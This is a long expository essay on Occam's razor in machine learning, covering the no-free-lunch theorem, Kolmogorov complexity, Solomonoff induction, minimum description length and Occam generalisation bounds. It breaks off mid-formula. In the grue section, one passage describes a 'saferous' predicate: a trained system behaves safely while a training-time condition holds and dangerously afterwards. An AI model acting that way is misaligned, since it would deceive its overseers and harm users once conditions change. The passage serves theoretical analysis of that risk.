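# Choosing the Simplest Function: Occam's Razor, Description Length and Kolmogorov Complexity in Neural Networks

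## Why data alone does not pick out a function

A finite set of examples does not determine a function's outputs on other inputs, and usually an enormous number of functions agree on the examples and disagree elsewhere. A learner therefore needs some rule for choosing among them. Occam's razor, as machine learning uses it, is the rule that a learner should choose the least complex of the functions that fit the data equally well. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued for decades over whether simplicity is a good way to choose, and what "simple" should mean for something as intricate as a neural network.

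### Functions, layers and training

A function, or mapping, assigns exactly one output to each input. In supervised learning, the most common setting, a learner receives example inputs with their correct outputs and has to return a function that also works on new inputs. The function its designers want it to find is the target mapping. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, borrows a textbook example in which a program has to decide which pictures from an underwater camera in a strait show a seabass. If the program reduces each picture to two numbers, the size of the main object and the overall brightness, each picture becomes a point in a square, and a candidate function divides the square into a seabass part and a remainder. The functions a learner can choose from form its hypothesis class. Here the class might contain only straight-line divisions, or it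 might also include quadratic curves, which give the learner many more ways to fit the same pictures.

A neural network defines a very large hypothesis class by composing functions, called layers, so that the output of each becomes the input of the next. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of adjustable numbers W, adds a list of adjustable numbers b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to every entry, for instance replacing negative numbers with zero. This gives σ(Wx + b), which the next layer transforms in the same way with its own W and b. A network of L layers therefore computes f(x) = f_L(…f_2(f_1(x))…). Without σ, the layers would reduce to one multiplication and one addition, so extra layers would not expand the set of functions the network could compute. The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. Their values determine the function, but many different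 settings of the weights give the same function.

Training is the search for weights that give a low loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on the training examples. An algorithm, usually some variant of stochastic gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that modern networks are flexible enough for training to routinely end with little or no error on these examples. A perfect fit is therefore easy to reach, and is little evidence of how well the network will do on other inputs.

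Generalisation is performance on new inputs, and it depends on where those inputs come from. Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account, assumes that training examples and test inputs are drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution, which the learner does not know. Under that assumption, a function's true risk is the probability that it errs on the next draw, and its error on examples held back from training is a fair estimate of that risk. The estimate is much less reliable for out-of-domain inputs, which are of a kind that the training distribution did not contain. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, mention image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. Such a classifier can do well on held-out photographs from the same collection but fail on a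 duck in a field. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* makes the general point that a simple system may succeed on held-out data and still fail when the test distribution changes somewhat.

### Three observations modulo 19

Choosing a function is difficult even without a change of distribution, and Ebtekar and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by counting. An unknown function maps each integer from 0 to 18 to an integer in the same range. Arithmetic is modulo 19, so 18 + 1 = 0. The function returns 4 at 4, 8 at 8 and 11 at 11, and the problem is to determine what it returns at 0.

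Each of the sixteen unobserved inputs can map to any of nineteen values, independently of the others, so exactly 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the data. The three observations have eliminated all but one in 6,859 of the original functions, but the remaining functions are still divided evenly among the possible values at input 0. For each of those values, the other fifteen unobserved inputs are free, which leaves 19^15 functions, about 15 quintillion.

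Most people would nonetheless guess f1(x) = x, and so answer 0. Another candidate is f2(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). At each observed input one of the factors is zero, so f2 agrees with f1 there. At 0 the product is (−4)(−8)(−11) = −352, which is 9 modulo 19, so f2(0) = 9. Both functions fit the data perfectly, so no measure of fit can distinguish them.

Class size does not justify preferring f1 to f2, because both functions belong to equally small classes. A small class has fewer chances of fitting by accident, and there are only 19^2 = 361 straight lines, compared with 19^4 = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. But f2 also belongs to a class of 361, the functions x^3 − 4x^2 + a1x + a0 with a1 and a0 free. Exactly one function in each of these two small classes passes through the three observations. Ebtekar and colleagues grant that nobody would have thought of the class containing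 f2 without already knowing f2, but they ask what makes it look tailored and the class of lines look natural, apart from the preference for f1 that was in question to begin with. The lines do well if the target is f1 and badly if it is f2, and the reverse holds for the other class. Low degree is not a general standard of simplicity either. The function that returns 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest is easy to describe, but a low-degree polynomial fits it very badly.

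A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose f1 over f2. The term is neutral. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, a 2023 preprint by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, credits a 1980 report by Mitchell with the observation that no learning can occur without an inductive bias.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The same count works for any number of inputs and outputs. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and a learner has seen the correct output for m of the inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions fit the observations, and at any unseen input, each of the k outputs is given by k^(n−m−1) of them. This is the counting form of the no-free-lunch theorem. Any prediction method that relies on the observations alone is therefore right at a given unseen input for only one in k of the functions that fit. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*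 (2011) states the same result as an error rate: if all functions are equally probable, every algorithm has an expected error of (k − 1)/k, which is 18/19 in the example above.

Standard statistical practice does not solve this problem. A Bayesian who starts by giving every function equal probability will, after the three observations, assign probability 1/19 to each possible value at 0. Someone who draws fitting functions at random and keeps the first that also passes a test on held-out inputs has only added to the observed points, and the function's values at all other inputs remain as undetermined as before.

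Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to a more promising reply, that lines have worked on earlier problems and so should work again. Suppose, generously, that each past problem has revealed its target mapping in full. If the k^n possible mappings are numbered, a sequence of problems is a function from each problem's position to the number of its target, and the past problems are observations of that function. By the same theorem, each of the k^n mappings comes next in equally many of the possible continuations.

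They also apply the argument to evolution. In their toy model, each creature in an infinite population computes some function on the nineteen numbers. The creatures receive the inputs 4, 8 and 11 on successive days, and only those that return the input survive. If the first generation contained every function in equal proportion, the survival rate on a new input on the fourth day is one in nineteen, the same as chance, so selection has not helped. For the survivors to do better, the first generation must have contained more of some functions than of others.

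The theorem counts functions, but a count gives a probability only if every function has the same weight, and there is no mathematical reason to weight them equally. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real problems look nothing like draws from a uniform distribution over functions. Almost all data drawn from such a distribution cannot be reproduced by a program much shorter than the data itself. The length of the shortest program that reproduces the data is called its Kolmogorov complexity. At most about one bit string in 500,000 can be shortened by twenty bits or more. Yet when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real image and tabular datasets, most of the labels shrank well below the length of a direct encoding. For the image datasets, they could reject the hypothesis that the labels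 were random with extremely high confidence.

Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute the finding. They object that "low complexity" must be measured against some standard, and that arguing from the datasets people have met so far to the ones they will meet next is itself learning from past problems. That seems logically right, but it concerns what one can prove starting from no knowledge, and few learners start there. Mingard and colleagues call total ignorance about one's data an extremely odd state of affairs. They also explain why a learner can depart from the even spread with so little loss. A learner that beats chance on simple targets must fall below chance on others, but about half of all functions have the highest possible complexity, and hardly anyone wants to learn those. Falling very slightly below chance on each of them is enough to offset the gain on simple targets.

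### Occam's razor and three claims about it

The usual candidate for an inductive bias is simplicity. The familiar wording of Occam's razor, that entities are not to be multiplied without necessity, comes from John Punch, who in 1639 attributed it to the medieval friar William of Ockham. According to Mingard and colleagues, nobody has found those exact words in Ockham's own works. Philosophers distinguish a razor that limits how many things a theory postulates from one that limits how complicated the theory itself is, and machine learning is mostly concerned with the second. Used as a tie-breaker, the razor says that if f1 and f2 both fit the data and f1 is simpler, we should choose f1. It is less clear what would make this a good rule, and defences of it often conflate three claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

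One argument for preferring simple functions is that they are more often true. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the Bayesian case for this. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible datasets, so it may assign less probability to the observed dataset than a narrower model would. In the modulo-19 example, if the target is a line drawn at random, the probability of the three observed values is 1 in 361. If it is a random polynomial of degree three or less, nineteen of the 130,321 candidates fit, and the probability is 1 in 6,859. The data thus favour the lines by a factor of nineteen. But they favour the class built around f2 by the same factor, since one of its 361 members also fits. The argument therefore penalises flexibility but gives no reason to prefer one of two equally narrow classes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* also concedes that an equation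 can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says outright that it knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are likelier to be true.

A different claim is that preferring simplicity guards against overfitting, where a learner fits accidental features of its sample and does much worse on new data. This can hold even if the truth is complicated. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, an earlier paper with the same main title, defends a qualified version of the claim. In a sufficiently restricted hypothesis class, error on the training data is a good guide to error on new data from the same distribution. This guarantee applies to the class as a whole. Judea Pearl warned in 1978 that replacing the simple hypotheses with an arbitrary collection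 of equal number would give identical results, and the class built around f2 is such a collection. A small class may also contain nothing close to the target mapping, and the learner then does badly on both training and new data. Choosing a suitable small class requires prior knowledge of the problem.

Experiments can test whether neural networks, as people build and train them in practice, tend to learn simple functions. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on functions of seven binary inputs, showing them 64 of the 128 possible inputs. About 2 × 10^19 functions (2^64) fit those 64 examples, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The trained networks did far better than chance when the target was simple, and poorly when it was very complex. Changing the starting weights in a way that weakened the tendency towards simple functions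 increased errors on the simple targets. This is good evidence that the networks have the bias and that it helped on those targets. The bias does not make simple functions more likely to be right on other problems, and with the bird photographs it may well do harm, since "water in the background" is presumably a simpler rule than anything about beaks and feet.

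## Measuring simplicity in bits

Polynomial degree ranks the line f1 as simpler than the cubic f2, but it works poorly for a step function that takes only one sentence to describe. Description length is a more general measure that applies to every function a person or computer can write down. It uses bits to measure both a rule and the data that the rule fails to predict, so a learner can add the two. However, it doesn't specify which language the description should use, and critics of Occam's razor have focused on that gap.

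### The shortest program

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the measure now called Kolmogorov complexity. To define it exactly, fix a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can run any other computer's programs once it has a suitable interpreter. The complexity of a finite string x is then

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x },

the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and halt. A string of a million zeros has a very short program. So do the first million binary digits of π, although they look irregular. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none. The conditional version, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as an extra input.

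The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length of the shortest program that returns f(x) for every input x. In the modulo-19 problem, the program for f1 returns its input unchanged, while the program for f2 has to subtract, multiply and add. A program can also list all nineteen outputs, which takes 81 bits, so K(f) is at most 81 bits plus a fixed overhead for every function in that problem.

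K depends on the choice of U, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Let V be another universal machine. U can run an interpreter for V, so the interpreter followed by V's shortest program for x makes U output x. Therefore K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c, where c is the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant that depends on the machines but not on x.

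Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that how reassuring this is depends on whether the machines or the string is chosen first. For two fixed machines, the complexities per symbol converge as the strings get longer, but for a fixed string, the difference can be arbitrarily large depending on which machines are picked. A learner with one dataset is usually in the second situation. An interpreter for a practical programming language takes many thousands of bits, so for functions on nineteen inputs the constant is far larger than the 81 bits it is supposed to leave roughly unchanged.

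No program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose one could. We could then extend it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. Such a string exists because there are more strings than programs of up to a billion bits. The extended program consists only of the program for K, a loop and the number one billion, so it should be far shorter than a billion bits. Yet it prints a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. If the program for K is too long for this argument, we can raise the threshold until it exceeds the length of the whole program, because writing down a number takes only about as many bits as its logarithm.

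One can still bound K from above. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes the usual approximation: search for a limited time and take the length of the shortest program that has printed x so far. More time can only lower the bound, but in general nobody can tell when it has reached the minimum, because some shorter program may still be running. Mingard and colleagues instead used a measure that is easier to compute, based on the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm.

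### Every prior is a code

Programs used as descriptions should be self-delimiting, which means that a program's own bits determine where it ends. A prefix code does the same for any list of objects. It gives each object a codeword that is not the beginning of any other codeword. For example, 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix code, and the stream 110010 can only be split into 110, 0 and 10.

Short codewords are scarce. If someone tosses a fair coin again and again and writes the results as bits, the sequence begins with a particular codeword of length l with probability 2^(−l). It cannot begin with two different codewords of a prefix code, so these probabilities add up to at most one:

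Σ 2^(−l(f)) ≤ 1.

This is the Kraft inequality. For the four codewords above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so no fifth codeword can be added. Conversely, any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality belongs to some prefix code. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a complexity measure as any assignment of lengths to functions for which the sum is at most 1. At most 2^k functions can then have a length of k bits or less. A finite hypothesis class with N members also fits this definition if each member is assigned log2 N bits and every other function an infinite length.

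The inequality makes codes and priors interchangeable, where a prior assigns probabilities to functions before any data arrive. Given a code, 2^(−l(f)) can serve as the prior probability of f. Given a prior P, rounding log2(1/P(f)) up to a whole number gives code lengths that satisfy the inequality. *Minimum Encoding Approaches for Predictive Modeling* (2013) applies the same correspondence to data, so a code that encodes the data in few bits amounts to a probability distribution that makes them likely.

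In the modulo-19 problem, a neutral code gives each of the 19^19 functions a length of 81 bits. Suppose instead that a first bit of 0 means the function is a straight line, and nine more bits identify which of the 361 lines it is, while a first bit of 1 means an arbitrary function, followed by the usual 81 bits. Then f1 has a length of 10 bits and f2 a length of 82. A Bayesian who uses this code as a prior and sees the three observations will be about 95 per cent sure that the value at input 0 is 0. If a first bit of 0 instead means a member of the class built around f2, the two lengths are swapped, and the same Bayesian will be about 95 per cent sure that the value is 9. Each code makes the functions outside its favoured class only one bit longer than they were under the neutral code. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that "simplicity" can stand for any preference if no language is specified.

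### The universal prior

Solomonoff's idea was to let the programs of a universal machine supply the code. A function then has the prior weight 2^(−K(f)), so each extra bit of program halves it. For predicting a sequence of symbols he used a closely related quantity, which counts the longer programs as well as the shortest:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

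A program is minimal here if no shorter beginning of it produces x. M(x) is the probability that U prints something beginning with x when coin tosses determine the bits of its program. Solomonoff induction assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit after x being 1. As data arrive, it discards programs whose output doesn't match and leaves the weights of the rest unchanged. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, describes this as a compromise between Occam's razor and Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation consistent with the data.

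The total log loss of Solomonoff induction exceeds that of any computable predictor ρ by at most K(ρ) bits, however long the sequence. Log loss is log2(1/p) bits for each symbol, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the inequality M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ)) ρ(x) for every computable ρ, where M(x) is the probability that Solomonoff induction assigns to the sequence x. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the bound.

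No computable method can match this, by an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the symbols so far and adding a symbol to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step, while a program that generates the sequence loses nothing. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only because it is uncomputable. Longer and longer computations approach its predictions in the limit, but Sterkenburg points out that a later approximation may be less accurate than an earlier one.

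### A rule and its exceptions

The minimum description length rule, or MDL rule, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is a practical relative. The statistician states a code that a computer can evaluate, and then chooses the hypothesis H with the smallest total

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits for the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number of bits for the data D once the recipient has the hypothesis. This is a two-part code. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, treats it as the simplest member of a larger family, which also includes prequential codes. Because codes and priors are interchangeable, minimising the total is the same, apart from rounding, as choosing the hypothesis that is most probable given the data under the prior 2^(−L(H)).

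For example, suppose a geologist cuts a drill core into 64 slices, numbered 0 to 63 from the top, and wants to tell a colleague which are clay and which are sand. Slices 0 to 39 are clay and the rest are sand, except that slices 5 and 17 are sand and slice 52 is clay. They have agreed on a code whose first bit indicates whether the message uses a plain list, with one bit per slice, or a rule. A rule consists of the number of boundaries between layers (3 bits), the material at the top (1 bit) and the position of each boundary (6 bits each). The number of exceptions (3 bits) and the position of each exception (6 bits each) follow the rule.

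| Description | Format and rule | Remaining data | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of 64 slices | 1 | 64 | 65 |
| One boundary, three exceptions | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| Three boundaries, two exceptions | 23 | 15 | 38 |
| Seven boundaries, no exceptions | 47 | 3 | 50 |

MDL selects the single boundary with three exceptions. The seven-boundary rule fits perfectly, but making an isolated odd slice its own layer takes two boundaries, or 12 bits, and saves only the 6 bits of an exception. If the three odd slices had been adjacent, say 5, 6 and 7, two extra boundaries would have replaced all three exceptions. The total would have been 26 bits instead of 32, and MDL would have selected the more complex, three-boundary rule.

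Mingard and colleagues remark that the MDL rule, unlike the simplest form of Occam's razor, minimises more than the length of the hypothesis. If the learner permits no exceptions, the MDL rule reduces to that simplest form, "take the shortest function that fits", which Yang and colleagues use.

A two-part code also separates structure from randomness, which K(x) counts together. A random string has the highest possible complexity but no structure worth describing. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the length of the first part of the best two-part code to measure the structure in the data, and the length of the second part to measure the randomness. If the class of hypotheses is rich enough, the two lengths add up to K(x), apart from small terms.

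The result in the table depends on the code, and the geologist chose one that suits thick layers. A colleague who expected thin beds at particular depths could give those depths short codewords, and might then choose the seven-boundary rule for the same core.

### Green, grue and the choice of machine

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the general problem with an invented word. A thing is "grue" if it is green and has already been observed, or if it is blue and has not yet been observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the data equally well, but the second predicts that the next emerald will be blue. In English the first is simpler. A speaker who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if already observed, green if not) would need a long definition for "green" (grue if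 already observed, bleen if not), so for that speaker the grue hypothesis is simpler. Ebtekar and colleagues construct a version for AI training, in which "saferous" means safe as long as some condition that held throughout training continues to hold, and dangerous afterwards. Training a system on safe responses then trains it equally on saferous ones.

Neth restates the puzzle in terms of programs. In Python, printing zeros forever takes two lines, while printing ten zeros and then ones takes a longer program with a counter. This difference alone doesn't justify predicting an eleventh zero after seeing ten, because which program is shorter depends on which operations are basic in the language, and on some universal machines the order is reversed.

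Such a machine need not be very exotic. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that mixing any computable predictor into a universal prior gives another universal prior. Let ρ be the predictor that is certain of ten zeros followed by ones forever, and let M′ = 0.999ρ + 0.001M. After ten zeros, M′ gives a probability of at least 99.9 per cent to a one. Yet M′ is never smaller than a thousandth of M, so its total loss on any sequence exceeds that of M by at most ten bits. Any computable distribution over sequences of a chosen finite length can replace ρ, so one can choose a universal prior's predictions on datasets of that size almost at will and still keep its long-run guarantees. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) explains that this is consistent because the bounds on the errors of Solomonoff induction are finite but can be arbitrarily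 large on any particular sequence.

Defenders reply that such differences disappear with enough data. If the eleventh symbol is a zero, that rules out ρ, and M′ then predicts exactly as M does. More generally, the predictions of any two Solomonoff priors converge with probability one as data accumulate. This is a real constraint, but it doesn't set a number of emeralds after which green is the reasonable prediction, and for every number there is some machine that still favours grue.

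Neth is willing to grant the value of long-run agreement but raises a different difficulty. Nobody can compute a Solomonoff prior, so anyone who wants to use one needs a computable approximation, and two approximations may not converge. By Putnam's argument, each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and the other may well give that sequence a positive probability. When this happens, at least one approximation gives a positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement. A defender could admit only approximations that agree on what is impossible, but that would rule out some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid.

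No one has found a privileged machine either. Leike and Hutter describe how Markus Müller tried in 2010. He assigned probabilities to one machine simulating another based on the length of the compiler, then looked for a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. Requiring a machine to have a short compiler on some reference machine only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine.

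Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity contributes anything to the theory. Solomonoff induction's guarantees hold because it gives some weight to every predictor in a very large class. Any computable assignment of positive weights would provide the same guarantees, so describing the weights as program lengths is optional. He also finds little content in the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction, since for any computable prediction method, some choice of universal machine and time limit makes it count as an approximation.

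Another defence of Occam's razor relies on theorems about "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which give conditions under which a learner will very likely have a small error. Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, proves a very similar theorem that, on the usual interpretation, would justify preferring more complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that he leaves out key elements of the original algorithms, and that including them rules out any "Anti-Occam" algorithm. However, they defend the theorems as a pragmatic basis for designing algorithms, which is a weaker claim than that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

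### Length relative to what a learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that there is no absolute notion of simplicity, and propose measuring program length relative to the information a learner already has, which they call the learner's information vantage point. For example, the full text of *Hamlet* is a long string, but a compressed file is shorter, a command that downloads the play is shorter still, and the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for someone who has memorised it.

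Formally, they equip the universal machine with a second input, an oracle, that holds a string q of background information. This could be a snapshot of the World Wide Web, including interpreters for every programming language in use. M^q(x) is the probability that the machine prints something beginning with x when coin tosses supply the program and the program can look things up in q. Now consider a rival predictor with code p. The information that p contains about the data x, beyond what is in q, is

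I_q(p : x) = log2(1/M^q(x)) − log2(1/M^(p,q)(x)),

the number of bits by which adding p to the background shortens the description of x. Their main theorem bounds the rival's advantage in log loss:

loss of M^q on x − loss of the rival on x ≤ I_q(p : x) + c,

where c depends only on the reference machine. The proof is short. A learner with p in its background can run the rival's code, so the rival cannot beat M^(p,q) by more than a constant. The gap between M^(p,q) and M^q is, by definition, the information that p contains about x.

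A rival predictor gains nothing just by being longer. A program that carries an endless supply of random bits is infinitely long but contains almost no information about the data. The rival's designer can't produce such information from nothing either. By a second theorem, if a program of r bits generates p from q and random bits, the expected information that p contains about x is at most r bits plus a constant. In the modulo-19 problem, a predictor that settles on f1 after a single observation is easy to write, but one that settles on f2 must either wait for all three observations or contain equivalent information from the start.

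The reply considerably weakens the language objection, because a learner no longer has to pick the right language in advance. It can put every language it has into q, and a description that uses one of them then needs only a pointer to its interpreter. But the theorem applies equally to a learner whose whole background is gruesome, and it gives no grounds for calling that learner's predictions mistaken. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot promise accurate predictions, only that no realistic alternative will do substantially better.

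They still need a shared reference machine to keep c small, and suggest agreeing on one by convention. On short sequences, even a small c matters. Giving a probability of one in a thousand to the symbol that occurs adds about ten bits to the code length, so a bound with a ten-bit constant allows a confident, wrong prediction after ten zeros.

M^q is also uncomputable, so no one can run it, and it serves only as an ideal for a learner with unlimited computing power. The theorem holds only for log loss, which lets an uncertain predictor hedge. If a predictor must choose 0 or 1 and is scored by its number of mistakes, Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which M^q gets every symbol wrong, while one of "always 0" and "always 1" gets at least half of them right. Ebtekar and colleagues consider that sequence unnatural because constructing it depends on the uncomputable M^q, and they leave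 a bound for other losses to future work.

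## What choosing the shortest fitting rule guarantees

The guarantees of Solomonoff induction hold for every sequence, but they concern log loss and rely on a prior that nobody can compute. If we assume that examples are drawn independently from one distribution, we can instead bound the error rate, using any prefix code to measure a rule's length. A rule that fits many examples and takes few bits to write down will probably make few errors on further draws from the same distribution. This result, the Occam bound, is one of the PAC theorems that defenders of Occam's razor cite, and its proof takes only a few lines.

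### The Occam bound

If a single rule f is chosen before anyone looks at the data and its true error is greater than ε, it gets each example right with probability less than 1 − ε. The probability that it gets all n independent examples right is therefore less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). For example, a rule that errs on 7 per cent of underwater pictures has a probability below e^(−700) of classifying 10,000 of them without a mistake.

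The difficulty is that a learner looks at the data first and then searches for a rule that fits. With enough bad rules to search through, one of them will fit by luck. To control this we can use the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Let L(f) be the length of f in bits under some prefix code, and let δ be the probability of failure that we are prepared to accept. Give each rule its own error threshold ε_f, chosen so that

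e^(−ε_f n) = δ · 2^(−L(f)).

The probability that some rule fits all the data despite having a true error above its threshold is then at most the sum of δ · 2^(−L(f)) over all rules. By the Kraft inequality, that sum is at most δ. Solving for ε_f gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all n examples satisfies

error(f) ≤ (L(f) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Suppose a rule of 1,000 bits, about as long as 125 characters of text, fits 10,000 examples, and we accept a 5 per cent chance of failure. The numerator is 693.1 + 3.0 = 696.1, so the error is at most about 7 per cent. Reducing the chance of failure, δ, to one in a million raises the bound only to 7.1 per cent. The number of examples matters much more. In the modulo-19 problem, f1 was 10 bits long under the code that favoured straight lines, and with three observations the bound is 3.3, which is uninformative because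 an error rate can't exceed 1.

### What the bound depends on

The bound depends on the length of the rule the learner chose, not on how many rules it could have chosen. Yang and colleagues give the example of finite classes, where replacing an expert's class with one a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the length of each rule. That would raise the bound in the example above by 0.14 percentage points. They also prove that if a general language makes no rule more than C times longer than a specialised language does, the length term in the bound grows by a factor of at most C.

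If the target mapping has a description of k bits, we can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. The target fits the examples, so the shortest fitting rule can't be longer than k bits. Reaching error ε therefore requires at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, or on the order of k/ε. For a 1,000-bit target and an error of 1 per cent, that is about 70,000 examples. The theorem also covers fitting rules that are not the shortest. Using a rule twice as long as necessary roughly doubles the bound, which matters in practice because finding the shortest rule is usually infeasible.

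None of this implies that the chosen rule is the true one. If night pictures make up 5 per cent of the draws, a rule with a 7 per cent guarantee may be wrong about every one of them. The guarantee also doesn't limit the rule's errors on pictures from another strait.

Pearl's warning about arbitrary collections of hypotheses also applies here, because a code that gives short codewords to grue-like rules has the same guarantee. The guarantee requires only that the learner choose the code before seeing the data, so it doesn't cover someone who finds a fitting rule first and then gives it a one-bit codeword. A badly chosen code doesn't invalidate the theorem, but probably no short rule will fit the data, and the bound will then be too weak to be useful. Mathematics seems able to defend Occam's razor only by justifying trust in a short rule that fits, on data from the same distribution, whatever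 made the rule short.

### Rules that make some mistakes

A rule with a few errors on the training data needs a different inequality. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a rule's observed error falls below its true error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ · 2^(−L(f)) and applying the union bound as before gives

error(f) ≤ training error(f) + √( (L(f) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

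For the same 1,000 bits and 10,000 examples, the added term is 18.7 percentage points instead of 7, and reducing it to 7 takes about 72,000 examples. The square root appears because observed error rates fluctuate in proportion to 1/√n, whereas a bad rule quickly becomes very unlikely to make no errors as the number of examples grows.

A learner can trade training errors against length by choosing the rule that makes the right-hand side smallest. Vladimir Vapnik called this structural risk minimisation. *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (Manoj and Srebro, 2023) quotes a finer guarantee that combines the two forms. The learner's error exceeds that of a rule with length L and true error e by at most on the order of L/n + √(e · L/n), so the slow square-root term goes to zero as e does.

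### Fitting noisy labels perfectly

Real labels contain mistakes. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, whatever the input. Then no rule can achieve an error below η on new labels with the same noise. A learner that fits every training label has to encode the mistakes in its rule, so the rule gets longer as the data accumulate. Manoj and Srebro analyzed a learner that chooses the shortest program consistent with every noisy label.

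Recording which labels are wrong takes about h(η) bits per example, where

h(η) = −η log2 η − (1 − η) log2(1 − η).

The quantity h(η) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability η. When 10 per cent of labels are wrong, it is 0.47 bits. The ratio L/n therefore settles near 0.47 instead of falling to zero, and more data no longer improve the guarantee. Manoj and Srebro use a slightly sharper version of the Occam bound for perfect fits, error ≤ 1 − 2^(−L/n), which holds on average over training sets. As the training set grows, this bound approaches 1 − 2^(−h(η)), or about 28 per cent at 10 per cent noise.

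How well the program does on new inputs depends on how it stores the mistakes. It could contain the target and a list of exceptional inputs, as the geologist's message did for the drill core. New inputs would almost never be on the list, so the program would do as well as the target. But identifying inputs takes bits, and a shorter program could instead use a subroutine that produces a numbered list of random-looking functions, each of which flips the label on a fraction η of all inputs. Each function matches the sample's mistakes exactly with probability about 2^(−n·h(η)), so a list somewhat longer than 2^(n·h(η)) should contain a match. The program then only has to store the matching function's position in the list, which takes about n·h(η) bits.

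The function also flips labels on new inputs, which causes errors. The program disagrees with a new noisy label when either the function or the noise flips it, but not both. This happens with probability 2η(1 − η), which is 18 per cent at 10 per cent noise. Measured against correct labels, the program errs 10 per cent of the time, even though the target inside it never errs. Manoj and Srebro prove that the error of the shortest program tends to exactly 2η(1 − η) when the noise is independent of the input. If the noise may depend on the input, they prove only the 28 per cent upper bound, and they leave open whether the shortest program can ever do worse than 2η(1 − η).

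Researchers call this tempered overfitting, because the result is worse than the best possible but still better than guessing. The subroutine in the proof takes doubly exponential time to run, so the argument didn't carry over to small neural networks. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that works for them. Its networks have weights of 0 or 1 and units that output 0 or 1, and the learner takes the network with the fewest weights, at a given depth, that fits the noisy output of a small "teacher" network. To show that a small enough network exists, the proof builds one in which some units copy the teacher, others memorise the flips using roughly h(η) weights per example, and two final layers combine the results. The limits on error are the same as for programs, 2η(1 − η) for independent noise and at most 1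 − 2^(−h(η)) otherwise. They also hold for a network drawn at random from all the weight settings that fit, even when its weights far outnumber the examples.

The theorem's conditions are fairly restrictive. The networks need at least 16 layers, and the sample must be large compared with the square of the number of input bits yet small enough that inputs rarely repeat. The guarantee also depends heavily on one-bit weights. With Q possible values per weight, the ceiling on error under arbitrary noise becomes 1 − Q^(−h(η)). For sixteen values and 10 per cent noise this is 73 per cent, which is worse than guessing, so the theorem gives no assurance about networks with ordinary weights.

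The obvious remedy is to tolerate some training errors. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, determined how much tolerance a learner needs. Their learner minimises, approximately,

λ · L(f) + n · h(training error of f),

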